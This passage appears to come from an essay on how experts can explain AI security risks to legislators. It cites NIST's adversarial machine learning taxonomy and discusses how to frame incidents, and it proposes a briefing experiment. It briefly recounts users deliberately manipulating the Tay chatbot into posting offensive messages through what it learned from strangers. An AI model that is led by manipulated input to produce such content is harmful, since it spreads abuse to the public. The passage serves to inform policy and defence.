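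Experts can also be both vivid and accurate. When NIST published its taxonomy in January 2024, Apostol Vassilev, one of its authors, said that some theoretical problems in securing AI remained unsolved, and added, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil" (NIST, 2024). A legislator can remember this and use it when a supplier promises a completely secure product. SEI's winter hat example, though imaginary, is also vivid, and it helps people remember that the same flaw can matter for security in one place and not in another.

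An expert who cites a real incident should also say whether there was an attacker, whether the incident happened in a laboratory or in real use, how often similar cases occur, and what would have prevented it. For example, users deliberately manipulated Tay, a public chatbot, into posting offensive messages. This was the only case of its kind in MITRE's collection in September 2022, though companies may not report others. Better control over what Tay learned from strangers might have prevented it.

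Researchers could test whether such additions help. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He briefed each one on four bills, chosen at random from 16, so that he could compare their positions on bills with and without a briefing. Researchers could similarly give some legislators only the stop-sign story and others the story with its threat model, then ask both groups whether a stronger password would stop the attack.
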